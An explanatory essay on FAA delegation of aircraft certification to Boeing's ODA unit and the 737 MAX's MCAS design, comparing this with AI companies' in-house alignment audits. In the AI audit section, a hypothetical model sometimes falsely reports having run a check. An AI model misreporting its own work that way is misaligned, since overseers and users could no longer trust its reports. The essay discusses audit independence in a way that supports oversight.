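# Delegated aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX, and AI companies that audit their own models

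## What it means for a company to certify its own product for the regulator

Since at least 1958, American aviation law has allowed a company's employees, under certain conditions, to judge its products on the public's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the US, lets employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work, now under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing employees worked under that scheme on the 737 MAX, an airliner that had two crashes in less than five months. Some employees of AI companies now seem to be in a similar position, because they examine their company's models for dangerous tendencies before release. In both cases, the question is whether people can judge a product on the public's behalf when its maker pays their salaries.

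On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board, for a total of 346 deaths. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes to design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. The central design flaw was in MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

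### Two certificates

"Certify" can refer to two different approvals. One of them, the type certificate, approves a design. Under the federal regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR), a maker gets one when the FAA finds that the design meets the airworthiness rules and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. The certificate then covers every aircraft the maker builds to that design. The process took five years for the 737 MAX 8, from 2012 to 2017.

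An airworthiness certificate confirms that a single aircraft, identified by serial number, matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) also describes a production certificate, which comes between the other two and approves the maker's factory and quality system. The report is by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of outside aviation experts that the US Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes.

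The difference matters because the two certificates catch different mistakes. An inspector who checks a finished aircraft compares it with the approved design. If the design itself is dangerous, the aircraft can match it down to the last rivet and pass. MCAS was part of the design, so no amount of care at the end of the production line would have exposed the problem. The panel that blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 was a different sort of failure, a fault in how Boeing had put that aircraft together. (FAA inspectors, not Boeing's, were issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft at the time, so a government signature is no guarantee either.)

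News coverage can blur the difference between certifying an individual aircraft and certifying its design. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The decision concerns the final check of each aircraft, as the Reuters (Shepardson, 2026) and Associated Press (Funk, 2026) articles both explain. But someone who read only their headlines, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* and *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, could easily conclude that Boeing may now approve its own designs. When Shepardson wrote, the FAA had not yet certified two further versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. The trade publication Airways warned its readers that Boeing was not certifying the type designs.

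The 2026 decision therefore provides little evidence about whether Boeing's employees should judge Boeing's designs, which is the question the crashes raised and the focus of most of the argument over delegation and the 737 MAX. The FAA had taken away Boeing's power to approve individual MAX aircraft in 2019, after the second crash, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA then compared the results and, as Shepardson reports, saw "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. This is decent evidence about how Boeing builds aircraft and how its staff inspect them, but not about whether they should approve its designs.

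### Showing and finding

To get a design approved, the applicant must show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The regulations in the eCFR require the applicant to submit the design, test reports and calculations, explain how they demonstrate compliance, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA makes its finding only after receiving these, examining the design, and completing the tests and inspections.

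The certification work is divided into hundreds of small pieces. As the Special Committee describes the process, the FAA first decides which rules apply to the proposed aircraft. The applicant then submits certification plans, which list the analyses, laboratory tests and flight tests it will use to show compliance with each rule. Compliance findings, the formal decisions that a piece of the design meets a given rule, follow one at a time. The FAA issues the type certificate when every item in the plans is complete.

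Delegation changes who makes the finding that a product complies, but the applicant must still show compliance. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that federal law allows the agency to delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to "a qualified private person". The Special Committee stresses that the FAA remains responsible for the finding whether it is made by agency staff or by a designee (anyone outside the agency whom it has authorized), and calls designees "surrogates" for the agency. It also notes that FAA rules do not require agency staff to take part in every finding.

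A Boeing employee's finding can therefore count legally as the FAA's. The term "self-certification" is fairly accurate in that Boeing's own employees make such findings, but it is wrong if it means that Boeing approves designs on its own authority.

A regulator would agree to this mostly because industry has more people to do the work and knows the technology better. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees in the private sector against roughly 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. It also reported that certification experts at the FAA and in industry shared a belief that a system staffed entirely by the agency would fall behind the technology, because engineers who leave industry for government gradually lose touch with it. This is a serious argument, though the panel heard it largely from people with a stake in the system and described its own approach as "collaborative,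 not investigatory". The difficulty is that the engineers who know a new system best very often work for the company that wants to sell it.

### The engineer who has to sign

An invented case makes the vocabulary easier. Joan is a fuel-systems engineer at an aircraft maker. The company is an ODA holder, which under the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) means that the FAA has authorized it to perform certain functions on the agency's behalf. Inside the company is an ODA unit, a group of two or more employees who actually perform those functions, within limits laid down in a manual that the FAA has approved. Joan belongs to it, so she is a unit member. At Boeing, during the development of the 737 MAX, her title would have been "authorized representative". (Under the older arrangement the FAA appointed such engineers individually.)

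Joan's colleagues have designed a new fuel pump. One of the rules it must meet covers ignition sources inside fuel tanks. For the company's showing of compliance, they test the pump and write a report concluding that it meets the rule. Joan then reviews the report and decides whether she agrees. If she signs, the FAA has found that the pump complies with the rule. She is not an FAA employee, and the aircraft maker pays her for this work.

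The FAA could have made the pump a retained item, meaning one that its own engineers review. An FAA engineer would then have read the report instead of Joan, and nobody in her unit could have issued an approval that depended on the FAA's answer until the FAA gave it. The agency decides how much to retain mainly by risk. According to the Special Committee, it cannot delegate some matters at all, including unproven technologies, exemptions, and the special conditions that the FAA writes for novel designs. But to judge risk, the FAA relies heavily on what the applicant says about the design early on. If a company describes a system as routine, honestly or not, the FAA is more likely to delegate the decision to someone like Joan.

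Suppose Joan thinks the pump test was too short. Repeating it would take three weeks, and the first flight is two weeks away. Her manager might threaten to move her to another job, or he might politely ask her every morning whether she has finished. Or nobody might say anything, but Joan might also be responsible for keeping the fuel-systems group on schedule.

People in the industry call this undue pressure, meaning open or implied interference by the company with decisions a unit member makes on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022), a one-year notice, treats undue pressure as one form of "interference". It also includes reprisals, such as changing a unit member's pay, duties or place of work because she reported a concern. The U.S. Code defines the scope differently. Its *Interference with the duties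 of organization designation authorization unit members*, which Congress added in December 2020, covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the unit member improperly. It also covers the mere presence of other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA.

The threat plainly falls under the first part of that definition. Joan's responsibility for the schedule probably falls under the second, which doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. The polite daily question is harder to classify, since it is neither blatant nor a duty. The older regulation may still cover it, because the eCFR requires the ODA holder to make sure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect the unit's work, and does not require the interference to be blatant. None of these texts can do much about Joan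 knowing, without being told, that each week of delay costs her employer money.

### The auditor at an AI company

Joan signs with the FAA's legal authority, while an employee who audits their own company's AI model normally has only the company's authority.

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has harmful or deceptive tendencies, such as lying to users, hiding what it is doing, or working toward goals its developer never intended. Companies usually do these audits before they release a model. The auditors are often the company's own researchers, here called in-house auditors, and outside testers sometimes work alongside them on terms agreed with the company. Their findings can lead the company to train the model further, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or delay the release. The findings can also shape the system card, the report that the company publishes with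 the model describing its tests and their results.

Suppose Joan has a counterpart at such a company, Martin, who discovers that a new model sometimes produces false reports of having run a check. He writes this up and advises against release. His managers may well listen, but unless the company has adopted a binding rule against it, they can also release the model on schedule and describe the problem in a paragraph of the system card. If Joan refuses to sign, the certification plan has a gap that the company must fill lawfully, with a better test, a changed pump, or a finding by someone else with the authority to make one. Martin's objection leaves no such gap. Even if a law requires his employer to test its models or publish the results, that law does not by itself make him the regulator's representative.

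In aviation terms, then, an in-house alignment audit looks more like showing compliance than finding it. The company examines its own product, perhaps very well, but usually no public official, or surrogate for one, has the job of accepting or rejecting the result. Outsiders have to take much on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, and they think third parties are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors with access to confidential information, who could test a company's claims from outside, though these auditors would also be private bodies.

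Martin has less protection from pressure than Joan, but his employer also has less to gain by pressuring him. Unlike Joan, he has no statute that forbids a supervisor to interfere with an official function. Joan can also check the pump against a written rule about fuel tanks, whereas nobody has written an equivalent rule for how often a model may misreport its own work. A company that pressures Joan stands to gain a government approval, and passengers will board the aircraft because of it. Martin's employer can gain only a more favorable report, which the public is free to disbelieve.

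## How FAA delegation moved from individual engineers to company units

Joan's position, signing for the government while an aircraft maker pays her, is older than the FAA. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), which created the ODA, traces the government's use of private people to examine, test and inspect aircraft back to at least 1927. The big change since then is who holds the authority. For decades the FAA gave it mostly to individual engineers at companies like Boeing. In 2009 the FAA gave it to Boeing itself, which then chose the engineers.

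### From designated people to designated companies

The Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, began appointing designees in the 1940s. They included designated engineering representatives, who were engineers the agency authorized by name to make findings on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers, and others were consultants with many clients. Boeing had some on its staff during the 707's certification in the 1950s.

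Also in the 1950s, the agency delegated to whole companies for the first time. Because the industry was growing quickly, it let makers of small airplanes, engines and propellers do certification work on their own products. Congress then wrote the power to delegate into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and the provision is now in the U.S. Code section *Issuance of certificates*. It lets the FAA delegate both the work behind a certificate and the issuing of the certificate itself. On paper, the FAA keeps almost all of its authority when it delegates, because it can withdraw a delegation whenever it sees fit and can reopen and reverse a designee's decision without waiting for a complaint. Congress did not limit the delegation of critical design features until December 2020.

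More company schemes followed. From the 1960s, repair stations could issue supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design. From 1978, airlines and repair stations could develop their own data for major repairs and use it without FAA approval. In the 1980s, the FAA also extended some airworthiness approvals to organizations. By 2005, companies held 189 authorizations under these schemes.

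The 2005 regulation replaced all the older company schemes with the ODA. Companies could apply from November 2006, and the older schemes ended in November 2009. Boeing switched to an ODA that year and, according to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, used its ODA in the certification of the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X. The FAA also expected many individual designees at large companies to give up their personal status and join their employer's unit.

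A small wording change shows how far delegation had moved from engineers to companies. The proposed rule had described the members of an ODA unit as acting on behalf of the FAA's Administrator. The agency dropped the phrase because it implied that the members were the designees, when the designee was the company. Yet in the same document the FAA described designees as "legally distinct from and act[ing] independent of the organizations that employ them", which makes sense for an engineer, but it is hard to see what it means when the designee is the employer.

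### The case for delegating

The FAA's reasons in 2005 were mostly about workload. Congress's audit office had reported in 1993 that certification work had grown five-fold in fifty years, and the FAA's resources were not keeping pace with the industry. Overseeing a company would take less time than overseeing each of its engineers, leaving the FAA more time for the questions most critical to safety. The agency described this as a shift "from reviewing test results to overseeing the designation program". One commenter objected that FAA staff would lose sight of the technical detail, which would eventually reduce safety. The agency replied that it already managed some of the older company schemes this way, with good results. It also said, without giving figures, that approvals by delegated companies were equal in quality to its own.

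Manufacturers mostly wanted speed and flexibility. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2005) called the rule "a win-win situation". The FAA estimated that the rule would save industry about $3.4 million a year by letting companies schedule their work more efficiently. But 14 commenters opposed the rule, while 11 expressed general support. United Airlines opposed it because the airline would have to reapply for powers it already had. Two unions of FAA staff also opposed the rule and were still arguing against it in 2017.

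Defenders of delegation can also note that the Canadian and European regulators both delegate in some form, and they can cite the safety record. The Special Committee reports that the fatality rate on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019, although the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes both happened in fiscal 1996, so starting there makes the improvement look larger. The record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but much weaker evidence for the ODA. The FAA relied on individual designees for much of that period, and pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed a lot to safety.

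After the crashes, Dan Elwell, who had been acting head of the FAA, said the agency would need 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion to take over the delegated work. Mike Dostert, in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a white paper he wrote as an FAA engineer, attributes the figure to Elwell's testimony and disputes it. He points out that the FAA certified the Boeing 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 when its Seattle certification office had fewer people than it did when he was writing. But the FAA relied on designated engineering representatives for aircraft of that era, so his comparison doesn't address Elwell's estimate, which is for a system in which the government does everything. Dostert wanted the older kind of delegation back, which would presumably cost far less.

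### How an ODA works

A company that wants an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) sends the FAA a draft procedures manual and a description of the functions it wants to perform, its qualifications, its organizational structure and the proposed unit. The company must be qualified, and the FAA must see a need for the delegation and be able to oversee it. The company must also have experience as an organization. When one firm asked the FAA to accept new companies with experienced staff, the agency refused, saying that the group must have a history of working together and with the FAA.

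The FAA must approve a company's procedures manual before the company can receive its letter of designation, and the unit may then perform only the functions that the manual lists. The manual also covers training, record-keeping, the appointment of unit members, communication with the FAA about running the delegation, and the company's periodic audits of its own unit. The company may make certain minor changes to the manual by itself. FAA orders give further detail, and the agency can revise them without writing a new regulation. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2011) replaced a 2006 version, and the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013) stayed in force until March 2026.

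The company chooses the members of its unit. In 2005, Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association objected to any FAA review of individual members, which they thought contradicted the idea of overseeing a system. As a compromise, the FAA had companies submit proposed names before fully evaluating the candidates, so that it could object early. A company that had shown it chose well might eventually choose without FAA review. By January 2020, Boeing had 1,399 unit members, of whom 1,004 worked in engineering. Congress changed the rules on appointments after the 737 MAX crashes.

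For each project, the company sends the FAA a notification letter, and the agency decides which items to retain and which to delegate. The FAA can change the split during the project, and on the 737 MAX it delegated many more items before the project ended. Joan decides on the delegated items, as with the fuel pump. The company keeps the data and the record of her decision for as long as it holds the ODA.

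A team of FAA specialists supervises the company unit. According to the Special Committee, the team audits the unit in detail every two years, each specialist reviews his or her own field annually, and the team reads the notification letters as they arrive. The company is responsible for overseeing the unit's individual members. The FAA may also inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and for any reason.

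The 2005 regulation contains no separate procedure for removing a unit member who performs badly. The company manages the unit's membership and must assess its members periodically. The FAA can object to a candidate, restrict what the company may do under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), or suspend or end the whole authorization. These powers are strong but imprecise. An agency that delegated because it was short of staff cannot easily take back the work of a thousand engineers, and Boeing presumably knew this.

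### What changed for the engineer

Under the older system, Joan's company would have written to the FAA to recommend her. FAA engineers would then have watched her as a trainee and judged her knowledge of the rules, her technical competence and her ethics. They would also have decided how much authority to give her, which might have been more or less than they gave a colleague. Dostert sees this as a central strength of the older system. In the ODA, the company makes those judgments.

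Supervision also shifted toward the company. A designated engineering representative has an FAA advisor, who checks her paperwork, observes her work, and rates her as satisfactory, in need of improvement, or unsatisfactory. The company supervises a unit member day to day, while the FAA team looks mainly at the system she works in.

Under the older system, individual designees could take a doubt straight to an FAA engineer, so the agency heard about safety problems early. In Boeing's company unit, according to Dostert, members needed permission to contact the FAA.

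The FAA itself wanted fewer calls. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one purpose of the change was to limit inquiries to the agency's technical experts. Unit members therefore went through Boeing managers and advisors, who were supposed to pass certification issues on to the FAA in a more orderly way. Dostert reports something similar at General Electric, whose ODA manager indicated that FAA managers in New England had told the company not to have its unit members call because the local office didn't have the resources to answer.

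The reasoning has some basis, since Boeing had about a thousand engineers in its unit, the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen people, and many of the questions must have been routine. But the FAA also learned from those calls which parts of a design worried the people closest to it, which it needs to know when deciding what to retain. A manager who screens questions will sometimes hold back a worry, without meaning any harm, because it doesn't look like a question about compliance.

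The move to company units also changed what an engineer has to lose, although the company pays her salary under either system. A designated engineering representative holds a designation in her own name, and the FAA can end it. That gives her a reason to protect her reputation with the agency even when her manager is impatient. A unit member has no such designation. Her employer manages the unit, so the company whose schedule she might delay also has a large say in whether she keeps her authority.

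This comparison probably makes the older system look somewhat better than it was. Dostert was an FAA engineer defending a form of oversight that gave FAA engineers a bigger role, and Boeing paid its designated engineering representatives just as it later paid its unit members. In 2004, before the ODA existed, Congress's audit office told the FAA to manage its designees better. The ODA rule also gave unit members a real protection by requiring the company to keep conflicting work and interference away from them. When Raytheon and GAMA questioned the wording, the FAA kept it because it also prohibited interference by the company itself. Still, an engineer who needs her manager's permission to phone the regulator is much less able to use that protection than one who can call directly.

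### The warnings before the crashes

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, issued the first warning less than two years after the ODA fully replaced the older company schemes. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (June 2011) called for better monitoring of ODA personnel and better training of FAA engineers. In November 2011, in a list of the department's main challenges that the House Committee quotes, the office reported that some FAA offices had not effectively tracked or dealt with ODA personnel who performed poorly. It added that the ODA had "significantly reduced FAA's role in approving individuals" who worked on the agency's behalf. The watchdog had therefore identified the change in appointments, and its likely downside, more than five years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

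Congress and the industry, meanwhile, were pushing for more delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process, and that May a joint committee recommended that the agency expand the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program and use it fully. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, a senior FAA manager, and Christine Thompson, an advisor in Boeing's ODA. This was neither secret nor improper, since the point was to consult the industry, but it meant that a Boeing employee helped lead the group that advised the FAA on how much to delegate to companies like Boeing.

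In January 2013 the lithium batteries of two 787s caught fire or overheated, and regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for about three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a titanium box. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the fire on a Japan Airlines 787 in Boston and concluded that Boeing had not analyzed how bad a battery fire could get, and that the FAA's reviewers had missed this. According to Dostert, FAA safety engineers went to Washington after the grounding to tell managers that the delegation system was broken.

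The 787 is a more ambiguous case than its critics tend to admit. The failure was in the design, and Boeing had certified the aircraft through its ODA, so it is a closer precedent for MCAS than any manufacturing fault. But the safety board blamed the FAA's review as well as Boeing's analysis, and government engineers can overlook hazards too. Even the House Committee, which is very critical of the ODA, accepts that delegation does not explain everything that went wrong with the 787.

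The inspector general's office returned to the subject in October 2015, at the request of Representative Peter DeFazio, who would later lead the House investigation of the 737 MAX. By then there were about 80 ODAs, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015). The auditors found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for determining how many people it needed to oversee them. Its inspectors and engineers also lacked the guidance, tools and data to concentrate on the biggest risks, and they often reported minor problems such as paperwork errors. It was at least as likely that the FAA was not looking in the right places as that the companies had no worse problems.

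One of the audit's recommendations, *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015), addressed this problem. AIN's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015) reported that the FAA was already working on a new risk-based process and hoped to have it in place within months. In 2005, the FAA had said it would look at fewer test results and watch the system instead. That plan depended on tools the agency was still developing ten years later.

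### The Boeing settlement

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. Most involved known problems that Boeing had failed to fix, had allowed to recur, or had been slow to report. The investigations covered problems such as fuel tank flammability, millions of incorrectly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft, and subcontractors who had falsified certification records.

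Boeing and the FAA settled all 13 in an agreement that took effect on January 1, 2016. Boeing paid $12 million, promised to improve its procedures, and faced up to $24 million more in penalties over the following five years if it fell short. The House Committee calls these sums insignificant and compares them with Boeing's gross profit of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. Gross profit overstates what a company earns because it leaves out many costs, but $12 million was clearly too little to change Boeing's incentives by itself.

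The settlement also required that the people in the top two positions of Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for Boeing, "to avoid any potential conflicts". According to the House Committee, the investigations had found employees representing Boeing's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. The regulation already required Boeing to keep conflicting duties from interfering with unit members' FAA work, but six years after Boeing moved to the ODA, the FAA still felt it necessary to add this term.

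The settlement shows that the FAA knew during the 737 MAX's certification that the separation between Boeing and its ODA was not working as intended at the top of the unit. Much of the settlement concerned manufacturing and late paperwork rather than bad design approvals, so it is not evidence that Boeing's unit members were approving unsafe designs.

### The unions' dissent

The FAA nevertheless planned to delegate more. Its managers proposed to reorganize the certification service and cut the share of its resources directly involved in the "critical path" of certification from about 40 percent to 15 percent. The critical path is the series of steps that delay a whole project when they run late. Three unions representing the service's employees, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, objected in their *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017).

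When the unions asked what was driving the change, they were told it was action by Congress, industry's concerns over FAA involvement in the critical path, and a lack of resources. The FAA also expected the reorganization to make approvals faster and more predictable and to help it manage safety risk. Its managers wanted to agree on methods with companies earlier and then put more effort into overseeing the companies' systems. The managers told the unions that they, too, wanted FAA staff to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk.

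The unions denied that there was a shortage. They wrote that staffing in the certification service had risen continually, while its workload had been stable for a decade and the number of designees had fallen. The unions and the managers could both be partly right. Dostert notes that many of the new positions went to the office overseeing Boeing and to other new organizations, while staffing in the local certification offices stayed flat. The FAA may well have had too few engineers to examine designs, partly because of where it had chosen to put its people.

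The unions' best evidence was a list of "certification saves", cases in which FAA staff had caught a dangerous or non-compliant design before it entered service. They included fuel vents in a lightning-exposed zone of an Embraer aircraft and two ways a 787 could lose thrust. These cases support the argument for a "second set of eyes" better than any general claim about human nature, because the manufacturer had missed these errors. The list doesn't show how often the FAA's own engineers missed something, or how many errors company designees caught first.

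The unions also thought it was a mistake to replace early involvement with later audits. They argued that a spot check months or years after a finding is unlikely to uncover a dangerous feature, and that the aircraft may be carrying passengers by then. They doubted that a company facing large financial incentives would always judge its own compliance correctly, and said that assuming it would "contradicts human nature". Their examples of failed self-regulation included Volkswagen, the banks, and the certification of the 737 MAX's rudder system.

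They were not neutral, because the plan affected their members' jobs. They wrote that the FAA's Boeing office was so occupied with Boeing's certification needs that it devoted few resources to oversight, and they accepted that a separate oversight division might help. But they refused to support the plan until the FAA dealt with their concerns. Their report is dated February 6, 2017. Thirty days later the FAA issued the type certificate for the 737 MAX 8, and in July it went ahead with the reorganization.

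## How the 737 MAX was certified, 2011 to 2017

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's single-aisle airliner, and believed it had no time to create a new aircraft. It decided instead to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. That decision led to MCAS. The FAA approved the resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. Boeing's internal emails and records, which investigators later obtained, show who knew about the hazard from MCAS at each stage of the delegated system.

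Because Boeing kept the 737, it could apply in June 2012 to amend an existing type certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that, under the Changed Product Rule, the applicant must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet the airworthiness rules, some of which may be older versions. Nobody has to reassess the rest of the aircraft. The review team, which came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, thought this process worked well for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyze how all the changes interacted.

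Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with little retraining. The FAA grades this "differences training" from Level A, for which reading a bulletin can be enough, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The MAX program aimed for no more than Level B, which a pilot can complete with lectures or a computer course. Southwest Airlines, a key early customer, had demanded that its pilots not need simulator training, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and he wrote that a change connected with MCAS was among the things that might prevent this.

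This was an ordinary commercial goal, and pilots benefit when two aircraft behave alike, but it also gave Boeing a reason to want every new system to look like an existing one.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The older 737's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's bigger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher still, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

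The MAX also had a problem in the wind-up turn, a high-speed test maneuver that the FAA requires. As the pilot pulls back on the control column, the resistance should change smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened. Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When these proved unsatisfactory, they turned to software. At a high angle of attack, MCAS would push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

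Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides between flights. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where jetways and birds can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Although rare relative to the number of flights, such damage is too frequent for a system that depends on one sensor.

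Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force. On the tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power. The pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the column, whereas a MAX pilot had to carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which involves cutting the power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. When the FAA (2022) summarized its review of the corrected MAX, its list of MCAS safety issues included three that the tanker's design had addressed: the single sensor, the repeated commands, and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

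### The 2016 redesign

The original version of MCAS was much less dangerous. It activated only at higher speeds, and it required both a high angle of attack and a certain G-force, the load that people on board feel in a tight turn, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not trigger it alone. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX did not handle well near a stall at lower speeds either, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because a stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it to 2.5 degrees per activation, more than four times the old limit. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis* reports that the new version relied on a single sensor. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS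 had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

The program's senior leaders approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. Teal, who was responsible for the aircraft's design and certification, later told House investigators that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. No engineers reported to him directly, though he agreed that he "oversaw" their work in practice. The people who understood the details of MCAS worked several layers of management away from him.

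Teal also told the investigators that Boeing would have to update its certification plans to inform the FAA of a change to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the plans to describe the low-speed expansion. Boeing also had not updated some of the documents the plans required, including the preliminary system safety assessment, an early analysis of what could go wrong and how badly. It revised its own hazard assessment but did not send the revision to the FAA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing submitted no documents detailing the change. It also did not submit a formal review of the new MCAS, but The Bend Bulletin notes that FAA rules did not require one.

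Boeing denies hiding the redesign. It told the House Committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system in flight tests. The Committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new range. Both accounts can be true, because some FAA staff could learn about the change in a meeting or a cockpit while colleagues in another office kept working from the old documents.

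### Four seconds or ten

MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees a second. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, a pilot would respond within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees. The full 2.5 degrees would take a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have to correct more than twice as much movement as Boeing had assumed.

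Before the redesign, how quickly the pilot reacted mattered much less. At the same rate, MCAS would have reached its old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stopped, so a pilot who responded after four seconds would have faced the same stabilizer movement as one who responded after ten.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly as long as the sensor kept reading high. Boeing expected pilots to cancel each activation by trimming the stabilizer back to its previous position. But if a pilot busy with other alarms undid only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations, more than a single activation could move it. When Indonesian investigators simulated repeated activations with no correction from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move after two. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and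 four times on the Ethiopian one.

Boeing made the four-second assumption because it expected an unwanted MCAS activation to feel like a runaway stabilizer, a fault that pilots train for. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with a runaway in about that time. But a failed angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other warnings. On Lion Air flight 610, the pilots had a shaking control column and false airspeed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to such a combination. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

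The number of seconds mattered because it helped determine the hazard category. Aviation engineers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic by how bad the consequences would be. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill multiple people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. A worse category requires more protection in the design and more evidence that the protection works. The House Committee quotes FAA guidance, from a document on small aircraft, that the failure of a single component should never be catastrophic. If Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it would have been very hard to justify using one sensor, but its actual rating was not severe enough to require a second.

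Boeing had evidence that the rating might be too low. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds to flip the switch that cuts power to the motor, and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether the team should keep the rating at hazardous or raise it, assuming that some pilots would not react quickly enough.

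Boeing did not raise the rating. From 2015 to 2018, it repeated the ten-second result in six internal coordination sheets, which also gave four seconds as the typical reaction time. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives (its unit members) prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. The House Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the sheets. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said they had not known of the result. According to the Committee, no specific rule required Boeing to report it.

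The email describes only two pilots, which is little evidence that a four-second reaction is typical. One slow pilot in a simulator also proves little about pilots in general, and airlines do not fly wind-up turns with passengers on board. After the redesign, however, MCAS could also activate in slower flight, where airline pilots were more likely to encounter it, and Boeing left the wording about reaction times virtually unchanged.

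Boeing also did not share with the FAA its analysis of the probability of various failures. Boeing had identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but considered this acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. The Columbian reports that Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document that it did not have to submit. The FAA therefore had no opportunity to ask why a low probability was good enough when the system depended on one sensor with a known history of damage.

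### How the work moved to Boeing

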